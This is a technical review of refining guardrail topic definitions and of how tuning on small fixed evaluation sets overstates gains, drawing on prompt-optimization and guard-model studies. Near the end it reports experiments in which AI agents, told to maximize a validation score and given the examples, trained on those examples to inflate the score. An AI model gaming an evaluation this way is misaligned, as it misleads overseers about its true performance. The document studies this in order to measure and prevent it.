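Recommended lengths for definitions differ by a factor of more than ten. Netskope's *AI Guardrails Custom Topics* warns that descriptions of five words or fewer can be ambiguous, while Prisma AIRS CLI says that short descriptions consistently outperform longer, more specific ones. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists different limits for two versions of the same product. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends the greatest length, for a model that reasons about a full policy before giving a verdict.

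| Product | Recommended length | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Custom topics at Cloudflare | 3 to 6 words | 50 characters |
| AIRS, according to Prisma AIRS CLI | Under 100 characters | 250 characters |
| Custom topics at Netskope | More than 5 words | 50 words |
| Bedrock denied topics, according to AWS | No figure | 200 characters (Classic tier) or 1,000 (Standard tier) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, according to OpenAI | 400 to 600 tokens | No fixed limit given; about 10,000 tokens still workable |

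A token is a word or part of a word, and 400 to 600 tokens are roughly 300 to 450 English words. A short verb phrase such as "seeking financial advice" gives Cloudflare's classifier a single, clear meaning to compare with each prompt. Adding detail would introduce more subjects that an unrelated prompt might resemble.

gpt-oss-safeguard can treat the parts of a policy as separate rules. OpenAI recommends sections for instructions, definitions, criteria and examples, with the criteria divided into what violates the policy and what is safe. The sentence "Questions from victims of fraud are safe" would fit naturally in such a policy, and the model could check whether a prompt meets that description. In a similarity classifier, the same sentence might pull victims' questions into the fraud topic. OpenAI also asks for examples on both sides of the line, while the example phrases in an AIRS or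 Bedrock topic all illustrate what belongs to it.

OpenAI warns that an overly long policy may confuse even a reasoning model, and that putting several policies in one prompt causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy. It also advises policy writers to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, which matters more after many rounds of edits. Its recommended range for policy length comes from what it calls early testing, without published scores, and it tells users to experiment.

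How a classifier processes text does not explain every difference. Cloudflare and Netskope both offer short custom topics, but neither company publishes enough about its model to show why one asks for brevity and the other for more words. A six-word description would meet both companies' guidance.

### Measured declines during refinement

Three experiments tracked what happened as a language model repeatedly revised an agent's instructions, network rules or annotation guidelines. None tested guardrail definitions, so the evidence about those is indirect.

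In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini refine its own skill file, a set of written instructions for an AI agent. The agent had to reproduce known software vulnerabilities by creating inputs that triggered them. It worked through 224 training tasks in 14 batches and revised the file after each batch. The researchers scored each version on 40 separate validation tasks.

In one run, the success rate on the validation tasks peaked at 50% at step 6 and then fell to the low 40s. Ullah and colleagues read the successive versions and found duplicated guidance, including two files with overlapping advice on delegating work. They concluded that the repetition had gradually diluted the instructions that had produced the early gains.

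The decline from 50% to 42.5% is a difference of only three of the 40 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The highest of 14 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck.

A follow-up run further supports the diagnosis. A language model labelled each proposed change as filling a gap or repeating something the file already covered. For repetitions, the editor could only reword or move the existing instruction. Validation success then kept rising, reaching 62.5% at step 11. The gain on 80 test tasks was smaller, from 48% to 51%. The final file was the longest of all the runs, at 4,219 words, so length alone cannot explain the earlier decline.

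In an earlier run, the editor inspected only failed tasks in 13 of 14 steps. In 57% of steps, it adopted at least one change that contradicted something the agent was already doing well, and the three worst drops in accuracy coincided with the highest numbers of such changes. When two proposals contradicted each other, such as searching more broadly and committing to one path, the editor adopted both 78% of the time.

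The editor in the AIRS loop has a similarly one-sided view. It is shown only misclassified prompts, so it sees a prompt that was classified correctly only after an edit has broken it. When Lu and colleagues showed an editor only failures, rather than both failures and successes, the average ratio of fixes to breaks fell from 2.23 to 1.91, though the editor still fixed more cases than it broke.

In *KubeGuard* (2025), Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues refined network policies for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. These policies state which parts of an application may communicate with each other. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each policy with logs of actual traffic and tightened rules that were too permissive. Its output became the input for the next round.

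| Round | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.385 | 0.504 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.593 | 0.673 |
| 4 | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| 5 | 0.787 | 0.633 | 0.682 |

Recall, the share of the required rules and changes that the model got right, rose by 0.208 over the first three rounds. All three measures fell in the fourth round. Sgan Cohen and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning, where the model removed legitimate rules along with unnecessary ones. They ran a fifth round to see whether the decline would continue, and F1 rose to slightly above its earlier peak.

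The recovery was incomplete, because precision remained 0.075 below its third-round level. Over the two additional rounds, F1 rose by only 0.009 and the balance of errors changed. Unlike the AIRS loop, this one had no rule for restoring the previous version after a bad round, so the fifth round had to repair the fourth's damage. The experiment shows that a single drop does not always lead to a lasting decline.

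Kim and colleagues took more precautions when they revised annotation guidelines for disease names. They gave the model examples it had already marked correctly and told it not to make changes that would reverse those results. Each new rule also had to state when it did not apply. Even so, the run that cut one type of missed mention from seven cases to one also produced new false positives.

That improvement came from a rule to mark conditions that appear in lists of a patient's or disease's features, including after phrases such as "characterized by". With this rule, the model found three terms it had missed in a title about a family with microcephaly, mental retardation and short stature. But it also produced a false positive in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation" in several organs. Both passages fit the rule, but experts labeled them differently.

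Performance still improved overall despite these regressions. GPT-5 revised the guidelines in this run, and on 100 separate abstracts from the same disease dataset, its recall rose from 0.68 to 0.71 and its F1 from 0.73 to 0.76. Kim and colleagues let the loop discard its latest revision whenever F1 on the ten development abstracts failed to rise, which limited the damage from a bad edit.

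## How a fixed evaluation set comes to overstate coverage

A revision loop that keeps only edits that raise the score depends on that score being accurate. On a small evaluation set, part of every score is due to chance, so repeated revision accumulates chance gains along with real ones.

### True performance, luck and the optimism gap

A definition's score on a set of prompts has two parts:

measured score = true performance + sampling error

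True performance is the score a definition would get on an unlimited supply of inputs like those it will be used on. The sampling error, which is the measured score minus true performance, is positive if the evaluation set contains unusually many prompts that the definition handles well and negative if it contains unusually few. If the prompts are a random sample and nobody has used them to write or choose the definition, this error averages zero.

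The standard error of the measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the definition's true accuracy and *n* is the number of prompts in the file. If *p* is 0.90 and *n* is 80, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points.

The optimism gap is the measured gain on the tuning set minus the gain on new inputs. Let *e*₀ be the sampling error of the first definition and *e*₁ that of the final one. The real gain cancels out of the subtraction, which leaves:

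optimism gap = *e*₁ − *e*₀

An unlucky first score widens the gap, as does a lucky final score. If a team builds its file mostly from prompts that the first definition got wrong, such as those in user complaints, *e*₀ is negative and almost any replacement definition will look like an improvement.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of false improvement: choosing the best of several candidates, testing many times, and writing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same data. The first two would arise even if every round used fresh data.

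### Choosing the best of several definitions

Suppose an agent writes ten definitions that all have a true accuracy of 0.90. It scores each on the same 80 prompts and keeps the best. If the sampling errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest of the ten will be 1.54 standard errors above zero on average. The expected score of the winner is:

0.90 + 1.54 × 0.034 ≈ 0.95

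With twenty definitions, the multiplier is 1.87 and the expected top score is about 0.96. The definition that gets it is no better than the others, so its performance on new inputs will still be 0.90.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. One definition in *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, is the difference between the chosen option's estimated mean and its true mean.

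Coverage behaves a little differently because it is the smaller of two rates, TPR and TNR. On a file with 40 violations and 40 harmless prompts, a definition whose true TPR and TNR are both 0.90 will usually have at least one measured rate below 0.90 by chance, so its measured coverage averages only 0.87. The highest measured coverage among ten such definitions averages 0.93. An agent that starts with one of the ten and ends with the highest-scoring one will report an average gain of about 6 points, although true coverage is still 0.90.

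These figures assume that the definitions make their mistakes independently. In the accuracy example, any two would then differ on about 14 of the 80 prompts, with one right and the other wrong. Successive revisions share most of their text and usually differ on far fewer. If any two differ on only three or four prompts, the best of ten overstates its accuracy by about 2.6 points instead of 5.2. Luck that all ten share, such as an unusually easy file, raises every score equally and so doesn't affect which one is highest.

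*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated this effect with candidates that all had a true accuracy of about 0.60 on a set of 500 questions. It also compared the best candidate with the best of three from a second, equally good system.

| Candidates tried | Overstatement of the best score (percentage points) | Share of trials in which it beat the best of three |
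|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

The effect remained even with 500 questions, far more than the 50 to 100 prompts that the AIRS tutorial recommends. The last column matters when a team compares two ways of writing definitions. If an agent makes 50 attempts and a person makes three, the agent's best attempt will nearly always score higher on the shared file, even if the agent is no better at the task.

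### Separating the choice from the score

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction for use after the search. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of labelled items not used in the search. It splits the pool at random, compares the candidates on one part, and scores the result on the other. It repeats this with new splits and averages the scores. In the simulation, the corrected estimate was within 0.3 points of the true value for every number of candidates.

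One method gives each candidate a weight based on its score instead of picking a single winner. When two candidates are nearly tied, the single winner changes from one split to the next, and the usual confidence intervals become too narrow. In one simulation, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time.

The weighting makes the paper's results from real prompt searches harder to interpret. On questions about mathematics and law, the winner's score was on average 1 to 3 points above the reference value. But the weights in these runs were almost equal, with a candidate scoring 0.40 receiving only 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 0.30. The reference was therefore close to the shortlist's average, which the best candidate would exceed even without luck.

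When Zhang and colleagues compared the winner's score with a reference for picking a single winner, the average difference shrank to 0.22 points. That figure probably understates the winner's curse, because they treated their pool of 1,100 to 1,250 questions as the whole population, which excludes any luck in the pool itself from the comparison.

A team that will deploy a single definition can score the winner on a sealed test set. For the ten equally good definitions, that score would average 0.90. The score is an unbiased estimate for the winner, but it cannot recover a better definition that the search discarded. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work fully open-ended searches, which keep generating new candidates based on earlier results.

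### Testing one revision after another

The AIRS loop tests one revision at a time, but keeping the best version so far amounts to choosing the best of all the versions tested. Suppose again that twenty definitions are equally good and that no two scores tie. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of apparent improvements after the first definition is:

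1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/20 ≈ 2.6

On average, 1.9 of these improvements occur among the first ten definitions and 0.7 among the next ten. The agent's log would show quick early progress followed by a plateau, much like real diminishing returns. Ties are common with 80 prompts, so a loop that requires a strictly higher score would record somewhat fewer improvements.

Testing each revision for statistical significance reduces the problem but does not remove it. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one of twenty independent useless edits passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

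Some of the edits that pass by luck will be harmful. Suppose an edit lowers true accuracy from 0.90 to 0.89 and changes whether the verdict is correct on one prompt in ten. On an evaluation set of 80 prompts, it has about a one-in-three chance of scoring higher than the old definition. If it did, the revision loop would keep the worse definition and record it as an improvement.

A lucky score can also cause better definitions to be rejected. Suppose the current definition has a true accuracy of 0.90 but scored 0.95, or 76 out of 80, by luck. A new definition with a true accuracy of 0.93 must classify at least 77 prompts correctly to replace it. If its errors are independent of the old definition's, it has only an 18% chance of doing so. The tuning score may therefore plateau because one early score was too high, even though better definitions are still possible.

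### Writing new definitions in response to the errors

In the examples so far, nobody used the file to write the candidates, so the number of candidates limited how much luck could raise the best score. Adaptive reuse removes that limit. A definition with a true accuracy of 0.90 has a 0.90⁸⁰ chance of getting all 80 prompts right, so an agent would have to test about 4,600 such definitions, on average, to find one with a perfect score. An editor who reads the errors can reach a perfect score in one revision by adding a rule for each of the original definition's roughly eight mistakes. If each rule matches only the prompt it was written for, accuracy rises to 1.00 on the tuning set but stays at 0.90 on new inputs, which is an optimism gap of 10 points.

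An agent can overfit in this way even if it sees only the scores and never reads a prompt. Suppose it tries ten small wording changes, each of which alters the verdict on one borderline prompt and has no average effect on new inputs. About five of them will raise the score by one prompt each. If the agent combines those five and they do not interfere with each other, the score rises by five prompts, or 6.25 points, with no real gain. The agent has used the scores to select changes that suit this particular file.

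An editor who can see the prompts can also copy one into the definition as an example, much like the warranty example that raised TPR to 39/40 on the fraud tutorial's file. Deleting the copied prompt from the file would not correct the score, because the editor would be removing a known failure. TPR would be 38/39, almost as inflated as before.

Wrong labels do more damage. Suppose someone mislabels as "block" a harmless question about how anti-money-laundering rules work. The guardrail correctly allows the question, but this is scored as an error. An editor who trusts the label adds "questions about money-laundering controls" to the definition. The tuning score rises, and the guardrail starts blocking bank employees' questions about their compliance training. If such questions make up 2% of harmless traffic, the true negative rate on new inputs falls by up to 2 percentage points.

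### A narrow rule and a general rule for the same prompt

As with the banking chatbot, a correction can cover a single case or a whole type of error. Suppose a guardrail that reads a full policy wrongly blocks a question from someone whose identity has been stolen. An editor might add one of two rules:

- **Narrow:** "Questions from people whose identity has been stolen are safe."
- **General:** "Questions from victims of any fraud about reporting it, stopping it or recovering money are safe."

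Both revisions correct the classifier's error on the prompt. A new question from a pensioner who has lost money to a fake investment scheme would reveal the difference between them, because only the general rule covers it. But the general rule also makes it easier for fraudsters to pose as victims.

The table compares both rules on 400 new harmless prompts and 400 new violations. The numbers are invented. Before the edit, the guardrail blocks 40 of the harmless prompts. Twenty of these come from victims of fraud, and four of those concern stolen identities. The general rule also lets through four violations from people who falsely claim to be victims.

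| | Coverage on the tuning set | New harmless prompts passed | New violations caught | Coverage on new inputs | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.900 | 360 | 380 | 0.90 | |
| Narrow rule | 0.925 | 364 | 380 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| General rule | 0.925 | 380 | 376 | 0.94 | −1.5 |

The two rules score the same on the tuning set because it contains only one affected prompt. The set therefore overstates the gain from the narrow rule and understates the gain from the general one. But a general rule is not always better. If the classifier had missed 30 violations instead of four, coverage on new inputs would have fallen to 0.875, while coverage on the tuning set would still have been 0.925.

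*MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a classifier that judges whether videos are safe. An automated research loop produced nine versions from about 5,000 configurations, all scored on the same 592 videos. One version used a separate cut-off for each type of context, and some of these groups were small. Its score was 2 points lower in a test that left out one context at a time than on the full set. A later version used a single cut-off and adjusted the predicted probabilities for each context, and its score did not drop.

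Adding 0.05 to every probability in one context has the same effect as lowering the cut-off there by 0.05, so the single cut-off that Kim and Park credit cannot be the whole explanation. The adjustments may have been smaller, or the loop may have fitted them less closely to the few videos in each group.

The loop used the same 592 videos to study errors, choose versions and decide when to stop. Kim and Park warn that this risks adaptive overfitting and recommend a separate test set for the final report. They measured their headline result, a drop in missed unsafe videos from 11 to zero, on the set that guided the revisions.

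### Why small files and flexible definitions overfit more

The statistical explanation predates language models. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied classifiers with a few adjustable settings, which a program tuned to get the best score on a limited sample. They start by dividing the error of such a score into two parts:

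expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average difference between the score and true performance over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the score changes from one sample to the next. An unbiased score can still be a poor guide, because the program uses only one sample. If the variance is high, the settings that score best on that sample may be far from the best overall.

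A larger sample reduces the variance. When Cawley and Talbot increased the validation set from 64 to 256 cases, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the true optimum. Expanding a guardrail definition's evaluation set from 80 prompts to 320 would halve the standard error, from 3.4 points to 1.7.

Adding adjustable settings can improve a classifier's tuning score while making it less accurate on test data. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that used one scale for all input features with a more flexible version that had a separate scale for each. The flexible version can imitate the simple one by making all its scales equal, so its best possible performance is at least as good. Yet it was significantly better on only one of thirteen benchmarks and significantly worse on most. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible version lowered the error measure used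 for tuning from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the error rate on test data from 16.7% to 22.8%.

A definition with 20 rules and 15 examples likewise gives an editor more ways to fit a file than a six-word description does. The comparison is loose, because a program can try any combination of numbers, while a person usually adds only rules that make sense. An agent that is told to raise the score, but not told to keep its rules general, is more like the program.

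Cawley and Talbot also tested a common shortcut, in which researchers tune the settings on all the data and only then split it into training and test sets. Because the settings had been partly fitted to the test cases, the estimated error rate was too low on all thirteen benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, even though the program had tuned only two settings. Kim and Park's check, which left out one context at a time, has the same problem if their loop had already used all 592 videos to choose the design. Splitting a prompt file in half after the agent has read the errors on it fails for the same reason.

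### How the tuning and held-out curves separate

In one experiment, Cawley and Talbot generated the data themselves, so they could calculate the true error. They repeated the tuning on 1,000 samples of 64 cases each and averaged the results. The error on the tuning data fell throughout the 100 steps. The true error also fell at first, but began to climb slowly after about 30 to 40 steps.

The table shows how the same pattern might look for a guardrail definition. The numbers are invented.

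| Revision | Coverage on the tuning set | Coverage on new inputs | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 5th | 0.92 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 8th | 0.95 | 0.89 | 6 |
| 12th | 0.97 | 0.87 | 10 |

The curves for the tuning set and new inputs rise together at first because early revisions fix common types of error, which occur in both. They separate as the remaining errors become rarer, because an editor who has only one example of an error can't easily tell which of its features matter and is more likely to write a rule that fits only that example.

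The gap can widen while the definition is still improving. Between the second and fifth revisions in the table, the gap triples, but coverage on new inputs rises by 2 points. Between the fifth and eighth, only the score on the fixed set improves. Coverage on new inputs falls only after the eighth.

The curve for new inputs falls when edits also change verdicts on other inputs, for example when a new example widens the topic or extra text dilutes the original description. A rule that only memorises a single prompt leaves all other verdicts unchanged, so the curve would stay flat. In Cawley and Talbot's experiment, every setting affected the whole classifier, so fitting the quirks of 64 cases altered its decisions everywhere.

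If the gap is widening while coverage on new inputs holds steady, the team can keep the latest definition but should not report its tuning score. If coverage on new inputs is falling, the team should go back to an earlier version. In the table, that would be the fifth revision, which does as well on new inputs as the eighth with fewer edits. The twelfth is still 7 points better than the original definition, so comparing it only with the original would not reveal the loss.

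## How much overfitting experiments have found

Most measurements of the optimism gap come from prompt optimization, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another. Others come from AI agents that train machine-learning models. Some related evidence comes from guard models, which developers train to apply safety policies. The measured gaps range from zero to about 20 points.

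### Prompt gains that partly carried over

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* compared gains on the tuning set with gains on new inputs. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models in up to three rounds. The tasks were legal classification, exam questions, instruction following, competition mathematics and removing private details from requests. Each run had a validation set of roughly 14 to 32 examples. This served as the tuning set, because from the second round on GPT-5 was shown which of these examples its last edit had fixed or broken. The new inputs came from a separate test set that was not used in the revisions.

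Of 19 runs, 17 ended with an edited prompt. Their average gains, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Runs | Gain on validation | Gain on test | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 10 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| The other four tasks | 7 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| All | 17 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

About two-thirds of the validation gain carried over to the test set. Twelve runs improved on validation, and three of those got worse on test, by one example each.

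The average gap between validation and test gains was 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.0 if the 17 runs are independent. The average is uncertain because single runs varied widely. The test gain ranged from 9.5 points larger than the validation gain to 18 points smaller, and it was larger in six runs.

The gap seems to come from the feedback rather than from choosing the best of several versions. Nine of the 17 runs returned the version with the highest validation score, and their average gap was 1.2 points. The other eight returned the last version, and their average gap was 4.3 points. The winner's curse would make the gap larger in the first group. This comparison is weak evidence because the two groups also differed in tasks and models.

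A separate check supports this: accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when the optimizer received them as feedback, compared with 73.4% when it had not seen them. Some of the 22-point difference may be real learning from the additional examples, but accuracy on examples the optimizer has read is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

The legal task is the closest to a guardrail because it depends on a written definition. The model had to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence law. When GPT-4.1 Mini was the classifier, GPT-5 rewrote its one-line instruction as a step-by-step decision procedure. Accuracy on the 25 validation cases rose from 76% to 96%, but the number correct on the 49 test cases rose only from 35 to 36, because the new prompt corrected seven errors but introduced six. With GPT-4o-mini, the validation score rose by 12 points and the test score fell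 by 2. The differences between the validation and test changes, 18 and 14 points, were the two largest in the study.

With sets this small, neither run proves much on its own, but ten more runs on the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini had similar results. Average test accuracy fell by 5.3 points in the five runs where GPT-5 saw the effects of its previous edit, and by 5.7 points in the five where it did not. All ten runs started from the same first rewrite, so their results are not independent.

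These gaps appeared even though GPT-5 had instructions to state general rules and not to reuse any example's scenario, even with the names changed. A search for eight-word sequences copied from the examples found none in 16 of the 19 final prompts, and only generic phrases in the other three. The search could not detect paraphrases.

### A drop of 28 points, with several possible causes

Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports a much larger loss. One of the methods compared was GEPA, in which a language model revises a prompt after seeing where the prompt failed. Singh ran GEPA for three iterations on 30 arithmetic word problems to optimize a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. The original prompt scored 62.4% on 50 test problems, while the optimized prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting.

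In the one run for which Singh gives training scores, GEPA raised accuracy on the 30 training problems from 33.3% to 40.0%, or from 10 correct answers to 12. An overfitted prompt should do well on the examples it was fitted to, but GEPA's prompt still failed on 18 of the 30, so it had not memorized much.

The starting scores are also hard to reconcile. The original prompt got 33.3% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems, a difference that a random split would rarely produce. The training problems may have been harder, or the two scores may come from different testing conditions. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh puts the model's starting accuracy at about 33%. If that is the right baseline, optimization changed almost nothing, since the optimized prompts got 34.0%.

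Other explanations are possible. The new prompts may have changed the format of the answers, so that the scoring program missed correct ones, or they may have made the model's reasoning worse on all problems, including the training problems. The published results are not enough to tell these causes apart.

The drop did not recur in Singh's other experiments. On a set of logic puzzles, the original and the GEPA prompts both averaged 79.2%. With another model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from around 70% to 71.1% after GEPA optimized the prompt on only 12 examples. If small training sets were the main cause of the drop, accuracy should have fallen more in that run.

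The 28-point drop in Singh's comparison is weak evidence about overfitting, but the comparison is still a good reason to keep the original prompt as a candidate until the end. An unoptimized prompt written for mathematics scored 70.0% on the arithmetic test, higher than any optimized prompt that started from the plain instruction.

### A hundred steps without overfitting

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for overfitting and found none. They tested methods that use written criticism of a model's answers to decide how to improve its prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions and rewrote its own prompt on three tasks: expert-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators.

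Melcer and colleagues ran the optimizer five times on each task. Each run made ten passes through 30 training examples, three at a time, for a total of 100 steps. Training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after the first, whereas if the prompts had been overfitting, it would have kept rising while test accuracy levelled off or fell.

A second experiment suggests why. Melcer and colleagues gave the optimizer wrong answers as if they were correct and found no significant loss of test accuracy. Even after 100 steps, the optimized prompts did not lead the model to give those wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the prompts mostly contain general advice about format and method, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short, and rarely anything specific to one question. Such advice can help even if the answer key is wrong. The tests could detect only large effects,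 so the wrong answers may have lowered accuracy by a smaller amount.

The hearsay runs and this experiment differ in at least three ways that could account for the different results:

- **Optimizer:** Melcer's optimizer saw three examples at each step, and a later step could overwrite a rule that an earlier one had added. GPT-5 saw all its working examples at once, which makes it easier to write one prompt that suits them all.
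- **Feedback:** From its second round, GPT-5 also learned which verdicts its last edit had changed on the set that would later score it. It could repair those cases directly.
- **Task:** The answer to a logic puzzle follows from the puzzle, so a prompt can help only with method. Whether a statement is hearsay depends on a legal definition, and a rule written for one case can change the verdict on many others.

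This explanation is tentative because nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The task probably matters most for guardrails. A model can solve a logic puzzle correctly even if the answer key is wrong, but it has to be told a company's policy on warranty questions. If an editor takes that policy from a wrong label, the definition will contain the same error.

One of the prompts in the study had a problem that an ordinary test set would miss. The correct answer to the puzzles about liars is occasionally "unknown". During one run, a language model acting as critic wrongly stated that a puzzle had a definite solution. The optimizer turned this into a rule that such puzzles always have definite answers and that "unknown" should never be accepted. The rule is false, but it raised test accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. It would fail on puzzles where "unknown"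 was usually right.

### Prompts that hold up on similar data and fail elsewhere

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in *TextReg*. They optimized prompts on two reasoning tasks with three objects each, such as working out the order of three books on a shelf. They then tested the prompts on new three-object questions and on harder versions with five or seven objects. One of the optimizers was TextGrad, from the family of methods that Melcer and colleagues studied.

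With TextGrad's prompts, accuracy on new three-object questions rose from 91.0% to 92.2% on one task and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other. A team testing on a held-out set of such questions would have seen no sign of overfitting.

The seven-object questions gave a different result. The table shows average accuracy on them and prompt length in tokens as the optimization progressed. REVOLVE is another optimizer, and TextReg is the one Fu and colleagues propose.

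| Step | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.0% (41 tokens) | 42.0% (41) | 42.0% (41) |
| 3 | 43.0% (246) | 45.4% (98) | 47.5% (135) |
| 6 | 42.3% (264) | 42.2% (121) | 48.6% (139) |
| 9 | 43.2% (289) | 44.0% (128) | 48.1% (152) |
| 12 | 39.8% (351) | 43.9% (131) | 47.0% (160) |

TextGrad's prompt grew to more than eight times its original length and ended up scoring 2.2 points below the starting prompt. The loss appeared only at the last measurement. Length alone doesn't explain the results, since REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's but less accurate.

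Fu and colleagues blame the combination of long prompts and narrow rules. In a counting task, "list each item one by one before giving the total" helps with every question, while a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when tomatoes come up. TextReg therefore discards feedback tied to particular examples and steers revisions toward shorter or more general wording when a prompt grows or narrows too much. On new three-object questions, TextReg's prompts were about two points less accurate than TextGrad's, on average over the two tasks, but they were 5 to 9 points more accurate on the harder versions.

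However, the experiment changed the model as well as the number of objects. The three-object scores come from Qwen2.5-7B, which had answered the questions during optimization, while the seven-object scores in the table come from two other models. Some of TextGrad's drop in score may therefore come from wording that suited only Qwen2.5-7B.

Users send guardrails requests phrased in ways that a test file's writers didn't think of, and a vendor may replace the model behind a product. A sealed test set from the same source as the tuning set would reveal neither problem. If one person wrote all 80 prompts in a file and a team seals half of them, the sealed half measures only how well the definition handles that person's prompts.

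### Overfitting in the guard model

Guard models can overfit before anyone edits a definition. Developers train them on many examples of violations, usually with the policy text included in the input. An operator can later swap in a different policy, which the model is supposed to apply. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested how well models do this.

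Researchers compared guard models with the general-purpose models that developers had built them from. One dataset used a common safety policy of the kind used to train guard models. The other used a financial services policy, with categories such as misconduct and the disclosure of confidential information. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a prompt violates the policy.

| Model | Common safety policy | Financial policy |
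|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general-purpose) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B (general-purpose) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Granite 8B (general-purpose) | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The general-purpose models lost much less than the guard models on the financial prompts, and one improved, which suggests that the guard models' losses weren't simply due to harder prompts. The smallest guard model, the 1B version of Llama Guard, was an exception, scoring slightly higher on the financial policy than its general-purpose counterpart (0.58 against 0.54).

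Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, which shows the effect of training more directly. After ordinary training on the common policy, Llama 3.2 1B's F1 for naming the category a prompt violated rose from 0.17 to 0.80 on that policy but fell from 0.19 to 0.02 on the financial policy. For the simpler decision of whether a prompt violates the financial policy at all, training raised Llama's F1 from 0.54 to 0.71 but lowered Gemma 2 2B's from 0.81 to 0.75.

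To fix this, they varied the policy during training, removing categories at random and rewriting some guidelines so that a previously harmless prompt became a violation. The model then had to read the policy to find the right answer. With this training, Llama's F1 for naming financial categories rose to 0.39, and its score on the common policy was 0.78, close to the score from ordinary training.

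This overfitting comes from the model's training, so rewording a definition neither causes nor removes it. It can still make revisions less effective, because a guard model that has learned to associate certain texts with certain verdicts may respond weakly to changes in the policy text. A team whose careful edits gain little could try the same definition on a general-purpose model before concluding that the wording can't be improved further.

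### Agents that see scores and agents that see examples

The most systematic test of adaptive reuse used AI agents to train other models. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude-based agents eight tasks, including predicting income from census data, classifying images, identifying the sentiment of sentences, generating images, and training a small language model. An agent edited a training program, ran it, received the new model's score on a validation set, and decided what to try next. Some runs lasted several hundred iterations.

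In the main experiment, the agents saw only their validation scores, not the validation examples. Their instructions were neutral, telling them to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. Seven of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the language-modelling task used 5 million tokens of text. Bertran and colleagues scored every improved model on a holdout set of the same size, which the agents could not access. On all eight tasks, the validation and holdout scores stayed close together throughout the search. Agents that were told only whether each new model beat the best so far did at least as well.

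Bertran and colleagues then tried to produce overfitting. They let the agents read the validation examples and told them their sole objective was to maximize the validation score. For several tasks, they also made the validation set much smaller, down to 200 images in one case, or added wrong labels. At 38 of the 102 checkpoints they recorded, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. For a model with 80% accuracy on the holdout set, that would mean more than 88% on the validation set.

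The agents got these scores by training on the validation examples. Some mixed them into the training data, and others used them for a final round of training. Early in a run, the validation and holdout scores usually rose together. After an agent started training on the validation examples, the validation score kept rising while the holdout score stalled or fell.

Because the agents' access and instructions changed together, the experiment cannot show how an agent with neutral instructions would have used the examples. Small sets and wrong labels were not necessary for the agents to train on the validation data, since they also did so in three tasks where Bertran and colleagues changed only the access and the instructions.

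### Reproducing a gain from a short description

Bertran and colleagues developed a test to distinguish a good method from one that has memorized the validation set. One agent reads the log of the search and summarizes the winning method in a few dozen tokens. A fresh agent receives this summary and the training data, but not the validation set, the original code or the log. It builds a model from the summary, and the researchers compare that model's validation score with the original model's score.

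The summary for one sentiment classifier named a standard pretrained model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings, and a capable agent can fill in the rest. In the score-only experiment, fresh agents given summaries of at most 32 tokens came within 5% of the original agent's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With a blank summary, they did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries conveyed what the search had found. In the language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, and performance dropped sharply at 8.

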